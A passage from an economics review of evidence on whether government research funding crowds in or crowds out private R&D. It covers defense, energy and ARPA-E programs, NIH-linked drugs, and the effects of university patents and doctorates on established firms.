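A military buildup can also lead companies to do more research because they expect larger weapons orders. Moretti and colleagues argue that this is probably not a serious problem for their estimates, because governments that suddenly need more weapons mostly buy existing designs. The estimates also change little when they control for an industry's future output or total military spending.

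Moretti and colleagues also tested whether military spending on purchases and wages, excluding research, predicts private research, as it should if companies were responding to expected orders. They found no such relationship, but the test may be too broad. Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2012) found that companies in American states do more research when government purchases shift toward high-technology industries. A measure that combines fighter jets with fuel and uniforms could easily miss that effect. Some of the estimated crowding in may therefore be a response to expected sales of advanced weapons, and a funder that doesn't buy products can't count on producing that part.

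### Effects in other countries

Public research spending in one country also seems to raise private research in the same industry abroad. For example, if the US government spends more on chemical research, German chemical companies do more research too. Moretti and colleagues measure how close countries are in several ways, including distance, income and the kinds of technology they patent. The elasticity ranges from 0.15 when they use income to 0.91 when they use technology, and only the education measure shows no clear effect.

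Foreign companies' own research has no effect in most of these comparisons, and in some it reduces research by their competitors. Moretti and colleagues suggest that government-funded research may be more useful to foreign firms because governments may require companies to publish their results or may pay for more basic research. The evidence for an effect abroad is weaker than for the effect at home because they did not use an instrument for foreign governments' spending. A new technology that attracted public money in one country and company money in another could produce the same pattern.

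### Higher pay for scientists

The studies so far measure spending, so they may count higher pay for scientists as crowding in. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised pay especially in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get similar raises, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*. This makes it less likely that pay rose for all engineers for some unrelated reason.

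Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. In the aerospace calculation, one public dollar raises total research spending by $1.64. If that overstates the increase in actual research by 30 to 50 percent, the real increase is between $1.09 and $1.26, and crowding in falls from 64 cents to between 9 and 26 cents. For a program with a measured m of 0.4, the same correction would remove nearly all the crowding in.

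Firms without federal contracts have to pay the higher salaries too. Goolsbee gives the example of computer makers that must pay more for electrical engineers because the government is funding research elsewhere. Such a firm may spend as much on research as before but get less research done.

Moretti and colleagues address part of this objection by looking at jobs and pay as well as spending. In their simpler comparisons, industries with more government funding employ noticeably more researchers, while pay rises by less. With the instrument, the French industry data show the same pattern, but the 26-country estimates are too imprecise to be informative. So higher pay probably does not explain all of the increase in spending in the funded industries.

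The estimates do not show where the additional researchers came from. Moretti and colleagues suggest that they may have moved from other industries or from abroad. If aerospace companies hire 100 engineers from computer companies, aerospace does more research and computing does less. A study of aerospace would report crowding in, although the country has no more engineers working than before. Goolsbee described this kind of crowding out, which comparisons between industries are badly suited to detecting.

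### American states

Comparing whole states captures some of this movement, because gains in one local industry and losses in another both count toward the state's total. Pallante and colleagues compared Defense Department research money with private research in each American state between 1968 and 2017. Some states' funding responds much more than others' to changes in the national military research budget, so the researchers used those changes to predict each state's funding.

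They found an elasticity of 0.11 to 0.14 over four to five years. Companies' research capital has averaged about 2.3 times the government's defense research capital since the Second World War. At that ratio, each defense dollar would bring in roughly 25 to 33 cents of private research. The figure would be higher in recent decades, when companies have paid for a larger share of American research.

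Employment in research-intensive industries also rose, especially for engineers. But engineers can move between states even more easily than between countries, so a state may gain engineers only because other states lose them.

### The economy as a whole

National data avoid the problem of engineers moving between industries or states. Fieldhouse and Mertens traced the effects of large changes in federal research budgets over 15 years and found very different results for defense and nondefense research.

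For nondefense research, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent in the December 2025 version of their study. A simplified calculation shows why the estimate is so high. The government's nondefense research capital has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so increasing it by 1 percent costs about 0.039 percent of GDP. They estimate that this increase raises business productivity by about 0.06 percent, after removing the effect of the roads, schools and other public works that tend to follow. If output rises by the same percentage, each added dollar of research capital raises output by roughly $1.50 a year. This return is to the whole economy, and most of it could occur even if companies never changed their research budgets.

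The estimates for defense research are inconclusive. In one, a 1 percent increase in research capital changes productivity by −0.13 percent, with a 95 percent range from −1.20 to 0.04. Productivity rises for a few years after an increase in defense funding but is lower by the end of the 15-year period studied, though the later decline is generally not statistically significant. Fieldhouse and Mertens think secrecy may prevent companies from using the results, or delay their use beyond that period. Defense increases also go more toward development, which receives up to 66 cents of each extra dollar, while nondefense increases put more into basic and applied research.

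Antolin-Diaz and Surico, cited by Fieldhouse and Mertens, are more positive about military spending. They find that it raises output and productivity in the long run because a larger share of government spending goes to research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens find that after defense funding rises, private research increases by a peak of 85 cents per dollar, not far from the 64 cents for aerospace. They also find a later decline, which Moretti and colleagues would not detect because they relate private research to government funding only one year earlier.

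The 85 cents also can't be attributed to defense research alone, because other public spending rises with it. An increase in defense research is followed by up to 93 cents of additional nondefense research capital and $1.88 of additional military equipment for each dollar of defense research capital. If companies responded equally to both kinds of public research, their response would be closer to 44 cents per public research dollar. Some of it could also be a response to the equipment orders. The later decline in company research is hard to interpret because government research spending also falls after the initial buildup. Companies may be cutting their research because public funding is falling, rather than because it displaced their own spending.

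The national data also bear on Goolsbee's argument about the supply of scientists. When nondefense funding rises enough to increase the government's research capital by 1 percent, the number of researchers in the country rises by up to 0.5 percent within three to eight years. New doctorates in science and engineering rise by more than 1 percent after about ten years. At least for nondefense research, the additional money does not all go to higher pay for existing researchers. Fieldhouse and Mertens do not find consistent increases of this kind after defense funding rises, so military programs may still draw mostly on engineers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

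These differences matter when governments cut spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, found that in recent rounds of American deficit reduction, research cuts fell mostly on defense. They warn that future cuts to nondefense research could damage productivity more.

### A larger and faster effect on output

A study led by Vincenzo De Lipsis at the University of Southampton, with colleagues at University College London and the World Bank, reports much quicker benefits. Using American data from 1947 to 2017, it estimates that an extra dollar of public research spending adds between $2.60 and $4.30 to output after one year (University of Southampton, *Public research and development money unlocks lasting economic growth*, 2026). It also finds that public research encourages private investment.

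The data consist of more than 280 quarterly observations of public and private investment, other government spending, taxes and GDP. Fieldhouse and Mertens, who discuss a 2022 version of the paper, compare its method to one that the economists Blanchard and Perotti developed for government spending in general. That method relies on the delay before governments react to the economy. If GDP falls unexpectedly this quarter, Congress can't change research spending until a later quarter. Economists therefore predict each quarter's public spending from past data and assume that the current state of the economy did not cause any difference between the predicted and actual spending. They then track output and investment over the following quarters and years.

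The method may get the timing and size of the effect wrong if companies know about the spending in advance. The University of Southampton itself reports evidence that businesses adjust their plans before the government has spent all the money. Fieldhouse and Mertens, who date changes by when the budget took effect, find no clear change in GDP for several years after nondefense research funding increases.

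The De Lipsis study also does not separate defense from nondefense research. Defense has made up 40 to 60 percent of federal research spending for most of this period. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that purchases of military equipment rise immediately after defense research budgets do. Those purchases count toward GDP straight away, so they could account for part of the $2.60 to $4.30 even if companies had not yet spent more on research.

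## Public energy research and private clean-energy innovation

Unlike the military, which buys many of the weapons it pays to develop, the US Department of Energy buys few of the batteries, solar panels and reactors that its research helps create. Companies have to sell them to utilities and households that may have a cheaper, dirtier alternative. The department's research money appears to lead to more patents, including many by firms that received none of it. The evidence on private investment is mixed. Howell found that small-business grants helped energy firms raise venture capital, but a study of startups funded by the department's agency for high-risk research found no clear advantage over similar firms.

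### Knowledge spillovers and unpriced pollution

Companies do too little clean-energy research partly because of knowledge spillovers, the benefits that other firms get from research they did not pay for. Even without spillovers, demand for cleaner technology would be too low. A power company that burns coal usually does not pay for the harm its pollution causes, so it has little reason to pay extra for a cleaner technology.

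Suppose coal power costs $50 per megawatt-hour to produce and does $30 of damage to other people, while clean power costs $75. Clean power is better for society, since the full cost of coal power is $80, but buyers will choose coal. If a research grant helps a company cut the cost of clean power to $65, buyers will still choose coal. A $30 pollution charge would raise the price of coal power to $80, so buyers would choose clean power even at $75, and companies would have a reason to spend their own money on making it cheaper.

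Research funding pays for knowledge that benefits other firms, but it does not make polluters pay for the damage they cause. Funding alone can create a market for the clean technology only if it makes that technology cheaper than the dirty one, which costs $50 in this example. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From*, therefore expect research subsidies to do little unless governments also require large cuts in emissions.

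### Displacement between research fields inside a company

A company that does more clean-energy research may do less research on something else. If an oil company responds to each public dollar by spending 50 cents more on solar research and 50 cents less on refining research, a study of solar research alone will report an m of 0.5, even though m for the company's research as a whole is 0.

Economists who model climate policy have made very different assumptions about whether new energy research displaces other research. Nordhaus assumed a fixed number of researchers, so new energy research fully displaced other research, and found that research prompted by climate policy brought little benefit. Buonanno and colleagues assumed no displacement and found a larger benefit.

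Popp and Newell first examined data on 16 American industries from 1983 to 1997. When companies across the economy spent more on energy research, industries that did little of it themselves, such as food and textiles, did not cut their own research. The results for industries that did a lot of energy research, such as oil refining, were too imprecise to show whether they did.

Popp and Newell then studied individual firms, using patents in place of research spending. Their main sample was 31 publicly traded firms that worked on alternative energy, which included wind, solar, fuel cells and liquid fuels made from coal. They left out firms that patented almost nothing except energy technology, because those firms had little other research to cut. They also left out very diversified firms such as General Electric, because energy was too small a part of the total.

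They tested whether a firm that increased its energy patenting reduced its other patenting. A growing firm may patent more of everything, so they adjusted for sales, capital and debt. They also used data from earlier years as instruments for each firm's energy patents.

Each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of another kind, which amounts to full displacement. However, the estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the test, and the earlier data were weak predictors. A similar test on 13 firms working on car technology found no clear displacement, but it had less than half as many observations.

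The displacement could have two causes. A firm that cannot raise enough money may have to give up a good project to pay for energy research. A firm with enough money may still move researchers to energy projects because they now look more profitable than the alternatives. In the 2009 version of their paper, Popp and Newell left open the possibility of a shortage of money, because firms patented more after their sales rose. In the published version, *Where does energy R&D come from* (2012), they conclude that the evidence points to firms pursuing higher profits rather than to a lack of finance.

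The kinds of patents that fell help somewhat in judging what was lost. Among 12 oil refiners in the 2009 version, the share of patents in refining and drilling was lower when the share in alternative energy was higher. Popp and Newell see this as an environmental benefit because the displaced research would have increased fossil fuel production. But shares have to add up to 100 percent, so some of this pattern is automatic. And about two-thirds of the refiners' alternative-energy patents were for fuels made from coal, so much of the shift was from one fossil fuel to another.

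The displacement may not have hurt other inventors much either. Later patents cited the refiners' alternative-energy patents about 7 percent more often than their refining patents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This test does not estimate m, because it relates one kind of company patent to another, not to public money. Energy patenting rose during the oil crises of the 1970s, when high prices gave firms their own reasons to do the research. The result also applies only to firms with several lines of research, because a startup with a single technology has no other research to cut. Of the 3,059 organizations with alternative-energy patents, 1,935 had only one such patent.

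### Patents by firms that received no grant

Howell's study of the Department of Energy's small-business awards could not measure any benefit to firms that never applied. Myers and Lanahan (2022) tried to measure that benefit in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*.

They used the fact that some states automatically add money to federal awards won by local firms. Suppose battery firms and wind firms each win $1 million in federal awards. If the battery firms are in states that add 50 percent and the wind firms are in states that add nothing, battery research gets a $500,000 windfall. The states mostly wanted to help young firms in general and did not judge the projects again, so the windfall should have little to do with how promising batteries are.

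To find which inventions the money might have affected, Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of the department's funding topics with that of existing patents, linking each topic to narrow classes of technology. They could then count every patent in a class, whoever filed it, without relying on citations to show that one firm had learned from another.

Myers and Lanahan (2022) estimate that for each patent produced by small firms with US Department of Energy grants, others produced three more through spillovers. About 60 percent of these spillovers were in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted.

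The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* describes an earlier version of the study, which gave smaller and more mixed results. Other American inventors produced between 0.5 and 2.5 extra patents per recipient patent, with the lowest figure coming from a count of only the patents very close to the department's topic. Inventors in the recipients' own states generally patented more, but those in other states patented less, by 0.6 to 0.8 patents for each recipient patent. Competitors may have given up on a technology when they saw a rival get ahead, which would be crowding out among firms that never received a grant. The gains in the recipients' states were larger than these losses.

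Using the broadest definition of a related patent, the earlier version estimated that the program cost about $1 million per patent counting only recipients' patents, and about $300,000 counting all American patents. As with NIH funding, though, extra patents do not show that companies spent more on research.

In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) study the Department of Energy's research budget more broadly, using gaps between what the department requests for each technology and what Congress provides. Some of these gaps reflect bargaining or local interests. In 2011, for example, Congress funded an unconventional fossil fuel program that the department had not proposed. They predict each technology's budget from the department's request and which party holds power, then treat the difference between the actual and predicted budgets as a windfall.

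In their preliminary results, 10 percent more accumulated funding leads to 2 to 4 percent more patents in a technology and a similar increase in doctoral dissertations. Not all of the patents are from companies, and the method assumes that Congress knows no more than the department about which technologies are promising. Still, the increase in dissertations suggests that public money can increase the number of energy researchers. That would make it less likely that public programs simply hire researchers away from companies.

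### How ARPA-E chooses projects

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) began work within the Department of Energy in 2009. Its model was DARPA, the defense agency known for funding high-risk research. ARPA-E hires technical experts as program directors for short terms. Each director identifies a technical need, invites and selects proposals, and manages the projects, with the power to change or end an award. Directors rely more on their own judgment than on outside reviewers' scores and tend to prefer more uncertain proposals, according to *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020).

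The agency looks for "white space", its term for technical areas that other funders have overlooked. In 2010, nine of the 25 startups it funded (36 percent) worked on energy storage, compared with 6 percent of all American clean-technology startups. Only one worked on solar panels. The department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which plans its spending around the expected development of existing technologies, funded eight solar startups that year.

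If the directors succeed in finding projects that companies would have skipped, ARPA-E should displace little private research. But the White House budget office has proposed abolishing the agency, arguing that private investors are better placed to pay for such work. Investment firms told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that they generally avoid unproven technologies. One publicly traded company said ARPA-E projects would not meet its required return of at least 20 percent a year. However, 56 percent of the startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 already had venture capital, so they had access to private finance, although their investors might not have paid for the particular projects ARPA-E chose.

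### What happened to ARPA-E's first startups

Goldstein and colleagues compared the 25 startups with three other groups: applicants that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, startups funded by the renewable energy office, and other clean-technology startups. All 1,287 firms were at most five years old in 2010. The comparison adjusts for age, type of technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

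The table compares each group with the other clean-technology startups in a smaller sample of 238 closely matched firms. The ratios come from converting the study's regression results, and a ratio of 2 means twice as much.

| | Patents, 2011–2014 | Venture capital, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by ARPA-E | 2.2 | 1.9 (not significant) |
| Rejected by ARPA-E | 0.6 (not significant) | 0.1 |
| Funded by the renewable energy office | 0.8 (not significant) | 1.8 |

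Startups funded by ARPA-E patented about twice as much as similar firms, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Startups funded by the Energy Department's renewable energy office showed no such advantage, so public money alone probably does not explain the difference. An earlier study, summarized by ITIF (2018), found that ARPA-E projects were five times as likely as the department's other research projects to produce both a patent and a scientific publication.

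The business results were weaker. ARPA-E's startups were not clearly more likely than similar firms to survive, go public or be acquired. The estimate for venture capital is nearly double that for similar firms, but with only 25 startups, the uncertainty range is 0.7 to 5.1 times. This range is compatible with no benefit or a large one, including one as large as Howell found for the small-business grants.

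The startups that won ARPA-E awards did much better than the rejected applicants, who raised about a tenth as much venture capital as similar firms. Either the awards helped or the program directors picked better firms. ARPA-E did not give applicants scores that would show who narrowly missed an award, so Goldstein and colleagues could not use a funding cutoff to separate these explanations. They suggest that the firms that applied may have had unusually risky or expensive plans, and that the awards may have helped the winners catch up with ordinary startups.

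An energy startup with a successful prototype still has to raise a lot of money. More than half of the firms in the study were manufacturers, which typically need expensive equipment and years of development. Many then have to compete with established suppliers selling the same electricity or fuel. Venture capitalists had rushed into the sector between 2006 and 2008 and left after poor returns. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that governments may also need to pay for full-scale demonstrations and buy the resulting products, because research grants do not solve the shortage of customers.

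### The federal cuts of 2025

According to *DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Department of Energy canceled 345 awards worth $11.08 billion between January 2025 and January 2026. It selected only 30 new ones, worth $3.58 billion, nearly all for nuclear power. Congress did not support cuts on this scale. It cut the 2026 budget for the department's science and energy innovation offices by only 3 percent from the year before, and it barred the department from ending awards just because they no longer fit the department's priorities.

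If companies mostly pay for the canceled work themselves, that would suggest the awards had been crowding out private money. If they abandon it and cut related research too, the awards had probably been drawing private money in. But growth in company spending had already slowed to 1 percent worldwide in 2024, the lowest rate since 2015, according to the International Energy Agency's *A critical driver of energy progress*. A further slowdown in 2025 or 2026 would therefore not be enough to show that the cuts had an effect.

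The government changed the market for clean energy at the same time, ordering a halt to work on an offshore wind farm and using emergency powers to keep coal plants open. A company that drops a clean-energy project after losing its grant may therefore be responding to the lost money or to worse sales prospects. Kizer and colleagues also ask whether the cancellations will make companies less willing to work with the department, which could weaken their response to new awards.

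## How established companies respond to university science

Companies benefit from government-funded university research through articles they can read, scientists they can hire and inventions they can license. Company patents often cite this research, but a citation doesn't show whether the company would otherwise have done the work itself. The most detailed study of established companies finds that they do more research when universities train more scientists in their area, and less when universities patent more inventions in that area. Articles alone seem to make little difference to how much research these companies do.

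### Patents that rely on federal research

*Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (Fleming, Greene and colleagues, 2019) covers US patents by American inventors since 1926. A patent counts as relying on federal research if the government owns it, if it acknowledges federal support, or if it cites a patent or scientific article that does. The share of such patents peaked at 30.0 percent in 2011 and was 28.2 percent in 2017. The number of such patents still doubled between 2008 and 2017, from 22,647 to 45,220, because total patenting grew.

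Startups rely on federal research more than other companies do. Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6 percent of the patents owned by venture-backed companies cited federally supported research, compared with 21.7 percent of all company patents. Fleming and colleagues suggest that young firms can't afford much research of their own and look for promising technologies elsewhere.

Company patents that rely on federal research also seem to be more influential. Those from 2010 received an average of 6.3 citations from later patents within five years, compared with 4.4 for other company patents. A gap remained when Fleming and colleagues compared similar patents. The federal research may have made the inventions better, or companies may use it mainly for their more ambitious projects.

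### A National Institutes of Health budget 40 percent smaller

Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat (2025) asked which new drugs have links to research that a much smaller NIH would not have funded. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used reviewers' scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants between 1980 and 2007, which they call "at risk". They then searched for links to these grants in the patents on 557 drugs that the US government approved between 2000 and 2023. All were small-molecule drugs, which patients often take as pills.

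The figures in the table come from MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*.

| Link in the drug's patents | Drugs | Share of the 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Cite any NIH-funded article | about 331 | 59% |
| Cite an article from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |
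| Acknowledge NIH funding directly | 40 | 7% |
| Acknowledge an at-risk grant directly | 14 | 3% |

The 51 percent figure partly reflects how many articles drug patents cite, so it doesn't show that half of all new drugs depended on the lowest-ranked grants. If each NIH-funded article had a 40 percent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, a drug whose patents cited four such articles would have an 87 percent chance of citing at least one from an at-risk grant. Among drugs whose patents cite any NIH-funded article, 86 percent actually do.

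The 14 drugs are linked much more closely to the grants, because the grants helped pay for the inventions themselves. They are 35 percent of the 40 drugs that acknowledge NIH funding, so the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants contributed to drugs nearly as often as the others. This fits the earlier finding that better-ranked NIH grants did not lead to significantly more patents. A budget cut would probably not have removed only the least useful research.

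### Why citations do not show crowding in

Suppose a drug company's patent cites a university study that cost the NIH $1 million, and the company spent $20 million of its own money developing the drug. There are several possibilities:

- The company would have paid for the study itself. The NIH saved it $1 million, and m is −1.
- Another funder would have paid for the same study. The company's spending is the same either way, and m is 0.
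- The company would never have started the project without the study. The NIH's $1 million led to $20 million of private research, and m is 20.

A citation to research does not show whether a company would have developed the same product without it. Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat acknowledge that companies might have developed some of the drugs without the research they cite. Fleming and colleagues likewise say they cannot estimate crowding out because they do not know what companies would have patented without federal research.

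Citations can also understate the benefits of public research because they miss the training of scientists and discoveries that reached a company only through someone else's later work.

### Articles, scientists and inventions

In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how what universities produce affects companies' own research. They studied 3,372 publicly traded American firms between 1986 and 2015. The focus on established firms matters because companies with more than 1,000 employees do about 80 percent of American company research.

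In theory, university research articles should make it cheaper for a company to invent things itself, and a larger supply of people with doctorates should make hiring cheaper. But a university patent might lead a company to do less research, because it can license the invention instead of developing its own, or because a startup brings the invention to market and competes with the company.

An earlier study helps explain why the last effect could be large. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied 800,000 scientific articles by company researchers and found that firms do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. A company that buys its inventions from universities, or stops competing in an area, has less use for its own research.

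Arora and colleagues measure how relevant university research is to each firm by looking at the firm's past patents and publications. If 60 percent of a firm's recent patents are in semiconductors, a new university patent in semiconductors counts as 0.6 of a relevant patent. They weight university articles similarly, using the scientific fields in which the firm has published.

For doctorates, they use software that compares dissertation summaries with summaries of the firm's patents. In December 2000, for example, Arifur Rahman completed a doctorate at MIT with a dissertation on the connections inside computer chips. The software rated it similar to several patents belonging to the chip company Lattice, although none of them cited it. Lattice hired Rahman the next year.

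### Using Congress to isolate the effect of funding

To avoid selection bias, Arora and colleagues look for changes in federal research budgets that come from politics. House and Senate subcommittees draft each agency's budget. Research budgets tend to be larger when more of a subcommittee's members are Democrats, and smaller when the majority party has a larger share of the seats. Arora and colleagues suggest that a party with a narrow majority has to fund more of what other members want.

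They use these two measures to predict the research budgets of 12 agencies and a group of smaller ones, then estimate how much each predicted budget affects the science relevant to each firm.

Suppose a change in a subcommittee's membership predicts an extra $1 billion for an agency that supports 20 percent of articles in materials science and 5 percent in computer science. The method assigns $200 million of this to materials science and $50 million to computer science. A firm with 80 percent of its past articles in materials science and 20 percent in computer science has a predicted increase of $170 million (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50). A firm with 10 percent in materials science and 90 percent in computer science has a predicted increase of $65 million. If relevant university science affects company research, the first firm's research should change more.

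Arora and colleagues construct similar instruments for university patents, using the agencies that funded the research the patents cite, and for doctorates, using the grants of students' advisors.

The approach has two main weaknesses. First, subcommittees also influence what agencies buy, so companies may be responding partly to expected orders, as in the defense studies. Arora and colleagues adjust for federal grants and contracts to the firm, but not for those to its customers or competitors. Second, there are only about a dozen agencies, and the subcommittees change mainly after elections, so the study has far fewer independent budget changes than yearly observations of firms (41,698).

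### The effects on company research

The table shows the reported effects of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms differ. Prominent scientists are those listed in a directory of accomplished North American researchers.

| Company outcome | More university patents | More doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | −51% | +53% |
| Scientific articles | −33% | +22% |
| Prominent scientists employed | −8% | +9% |
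| Research spending | −38% (not significant at the 5 percent level) | +33% |

University articles had no clear effect on company patents, articles or research spending once Arora and colleagues allowed for doctorates and university patents.

An increase of one standard deviation is very large here. The average firm had 266 relevant university patents, and the standard deviation is 512, so the increase nearly triples the number. For doctorates, the increase multiplies the number by about 2.5. The elasticities are easier to interpret. A 10 percent increase in university patents reduces a company's own patents by about 2.6 percent, while a 10 percent increase in doctorates raises them by about 3.4 percent.

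As in the aerospace calculation, multiplying by the elasticity is inaccurate for such large changes. The study's logarithmic equation gives a fall in company patents of about 25 percent instead of 51, and a rise of about 38 percent instead of 53.

Research spending is the outcome closest to the multiplier, but its estimated fall is among the least certain results. The study does not give a value for m, because it relates company spending to numbers of patents and doctorates, not to dollars of federal funding. A single university grant may also produce all three outputs.

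Universities that train more scientists in a field usually patent more in it too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of doctorates and university patents on company patents. When Arora and colleagues estimate each effect alone, the elasticity of company patents is −0.14 for university patents and 0.22 for doctorates. When they estimate them together, both are larger in magnitude, at −0.26 and 0.34. The signs stay the same in several other tests, including one that counts only articles from federal laboratories, which do not award doctorates, as a source of public inventions. But the sizes depend on how well the method separates the two effects.

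Another problem with the measure of doctorates is that a firm with more patents will usually match more dissertations, because the software finds the 1,000 most similar dissertations for each patent. Since a firm that patents a lot in one period often does so in the next, this could exaggerate the effect of doctorates. Arora and colleagues find similar effects with two other measures, which use the mix of a firm's patents but not their number, and this eases the concern.

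**Articles may matter more than the results suggest.** In at least half of the observations, the measure of relevant articles is zero, usually because the firm had not recently published in a scientific field. Limiting the study to firms that publish gives the same result, but the measure has other limitations. It uses only 25 fields for all of natural science. It also reduces an article's weight by 15 percent each year, so an eight-year-old article counts for about a quarter as much as a new one. Toole's work suggests that drug companies can take about that long to respond to basic research.

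The later version of the study, published in Management Science as *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, reports the same pattern for doctorates and university patents. Its conclusion about articles is more cautious. On average they have little immediate direct effect, but some companies benefit more. This fits the evidence better than the 2023 version's conclusion that established companies hardly respond to knowledge alone.

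### Why university patents might reduce company research

Arora and colleagues find that a company's market value falls relative to its assets when relevant university patents increase. If companies cut their research because they could license university inventions cheaply, their market value should rise instead. Arora and colleagues infer that university inventions mostly compete with established companies, probably through startups, although they do not observe the startups directly.

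In that case, the fall in company research is not necessarily a loss. A startup may develop the technology the established company gave up, perhaps with private money that the study does not count. Total private research could then stay the same or rise.

University patents have also grown much faster than doctorates. Universities began to patent much more after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it easier for them to own inventions from federally funded research. Between 1986 and 2015, the number of university patents relevant to the average firm rose from about 22 to 683, while the number of relevant doctorates rose from about 5,900 to 9,900. Arora and colleagues estimate that these changes together reduced company patents by about 1.5 percent a year. They call this effect small, but over the whole period it adds up to more than 40 percent of the average firm's yearly patents.

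This estimate is very rough because it extends the elasticities over a roughly thirtyfold rise in university patents. Still, it suggests that the effect of university funding depends partly on what universities do with their discoveries. With the study's elasticities, a program that increased both doctorates and university patents by 10 percent would raise company patents by about 0.8 percent. If doctorates still rose by 10 percent but university patents rose by 20 percent, company patents would fall by about 1.7 percent.

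### Leading firms and life sciences

Arora and colleagues found that leading firms respond differently to university science than other firms do. They define a leading firm as one in the top tenth for patents that combine technologies in new ways. More university patents had almost no effect on these firms' own patents, but a 10 percent increase reduced other firms' patents by about 2 percent. A 10 percent increase in doctorates raised patents by 3.9 percent at leading firms and 2.6 percent at other firms.

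Leading firms may need inventions so advanced that universities rarely have a substitute, and they may be better at putting new scientists to work. Arora and colleagues note that this fits the growth of company research in artificial intelligence and quantum computing. But part of the difference between leading and other firms could come from the definition, because a firm counts as leading in the years when it has many novel patents, and those patents also raise its total. The results for company articles, which avoid this overlap, show a similar but smaller difference. Leading firms still published less when university patents increased, but the drop was less than half as large as at other firms.

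Arora and colleagues also say that university patents do not reduce company research in the life sciences. Their estimates support this for articles by company scientists, where the negative effect disappears, but not for company patents, where the effect is nearly as negative as in the comparison industries. The negative effect on patents does almost disappear in electronics and semiconductors.

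### When federal grants to university researchers shrink

Companies can also respond to changes in public funding by paying for university research themselves. In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were funding more of this research.

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied what happens after such cuts, using records of every research grant at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They identified 61 narrow federal programs, such as one for cardiovascular research, whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in a year and later recovered. Often an agency had made the cut to offset an increase for another program that year. Babina and colleagues compared about 1,300 researchers who had relied on these programs with 16,700 others, adjusting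 for changes within each university department.

The affected researchers' federal funding fell by about 28 percent, but their total funding fell by only 14 percent, partly because private funding rose. Private funding rose by 15 percent across all fields, which is not statistically significant, and by 29 percent in fields where it was relatively common, which is significant only at the 10 percent level.

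This is evidence of partial crowding out, since private funders pay for more university research when the government pays for less. Private funders appear to have replaced roughly 10 to 40 cents of each lost federal dollar, though the exact amount is hard to calculate from average percentages. Some of this money came from nonprofits. Companies may also have moved money from their own laboratories or from other universities, in which case total private research would have risen by less than this.

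After the cuts, the researchers also became about twice as likely to patent in a given year, but their additional patents tended to be less influential. They published about 15 percent fewer articles overall and 26 percent fewer in more basic research. Their chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company, which Babina and colleagues use as a measure of founding one, fell by about 80 percent.

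The 80 percent figure is based on few cases, because at the average rate 1,300 researchers would start or join only about three such companies a year. The overall fall in articles is less certain than the fall in basic research, because it is no longer statistically significant when Babina and colleagues allow for similarities among researchers in the same department or program.

The contracts that come with private money help explain the changes. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or use them to start a company, while companies often claim broad rights to the research they fund. Of the researchers' patents owned by private firms, more than 40 percent belonged to a company that funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance. So even if companies replaced every lost federal dollar, other firms might learn less from the research.

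*The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that researchers with a larger share of federal funding were less likely to join an established company. The published version found no consistent effect on whether they did, so it offers little support for the idea that federal grants keep scientists away from these companies.

Arora's study of established companies and the study by Babina and colleagues both suggest that federal funding helps startups, which may be the competitors that lead established companies to cut their research. The two studies seem to disagree about patents. Arora's study finds that larger federal budgets lead to more university patents, while Babina and colleagues find that researchers patent more after losing federal money. Companies owned only about one in eight of those additional patents, so private ownership does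 not explain the difference. The results may differ more because Arora's study follows the growth of whole fields, while Babina and colleagues follow individual researchers after a temporary cut. A larger budget can increase the total number of university patents by paying for more researchers, even if each one patents less.

### Lasting cuts and the supply of scientists

A temporary cut to a narrow program may not show what happens when funding falls for good. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines a lasting decline. In 1970 the Department of Defense was the most important funder of university research in engineering and the physical sciences. By the mid-1970s its funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered.

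Young scientists who had relied on the money were more likely than others to leave universities. Many went to work in industry, where some patented more. Companies therefore gained experienced researchers at first, but universities trained fewer new ones, and innovation that drew on science eventually fell in the affected technologies. In defense technologies, patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined for a long time.

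This supports the finding that companies depend on universities for trained people. It also means that the movement of scientists into companies could have looked like a lasting gain in a study that ended a few years after the cuts.

### Why the results for biomedicine look more positive

In the study of NIH funding windfalls, company patents rose with public funding. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier version of that result (2.3 additional patents per $10 million) and warn against applying it to other industries.

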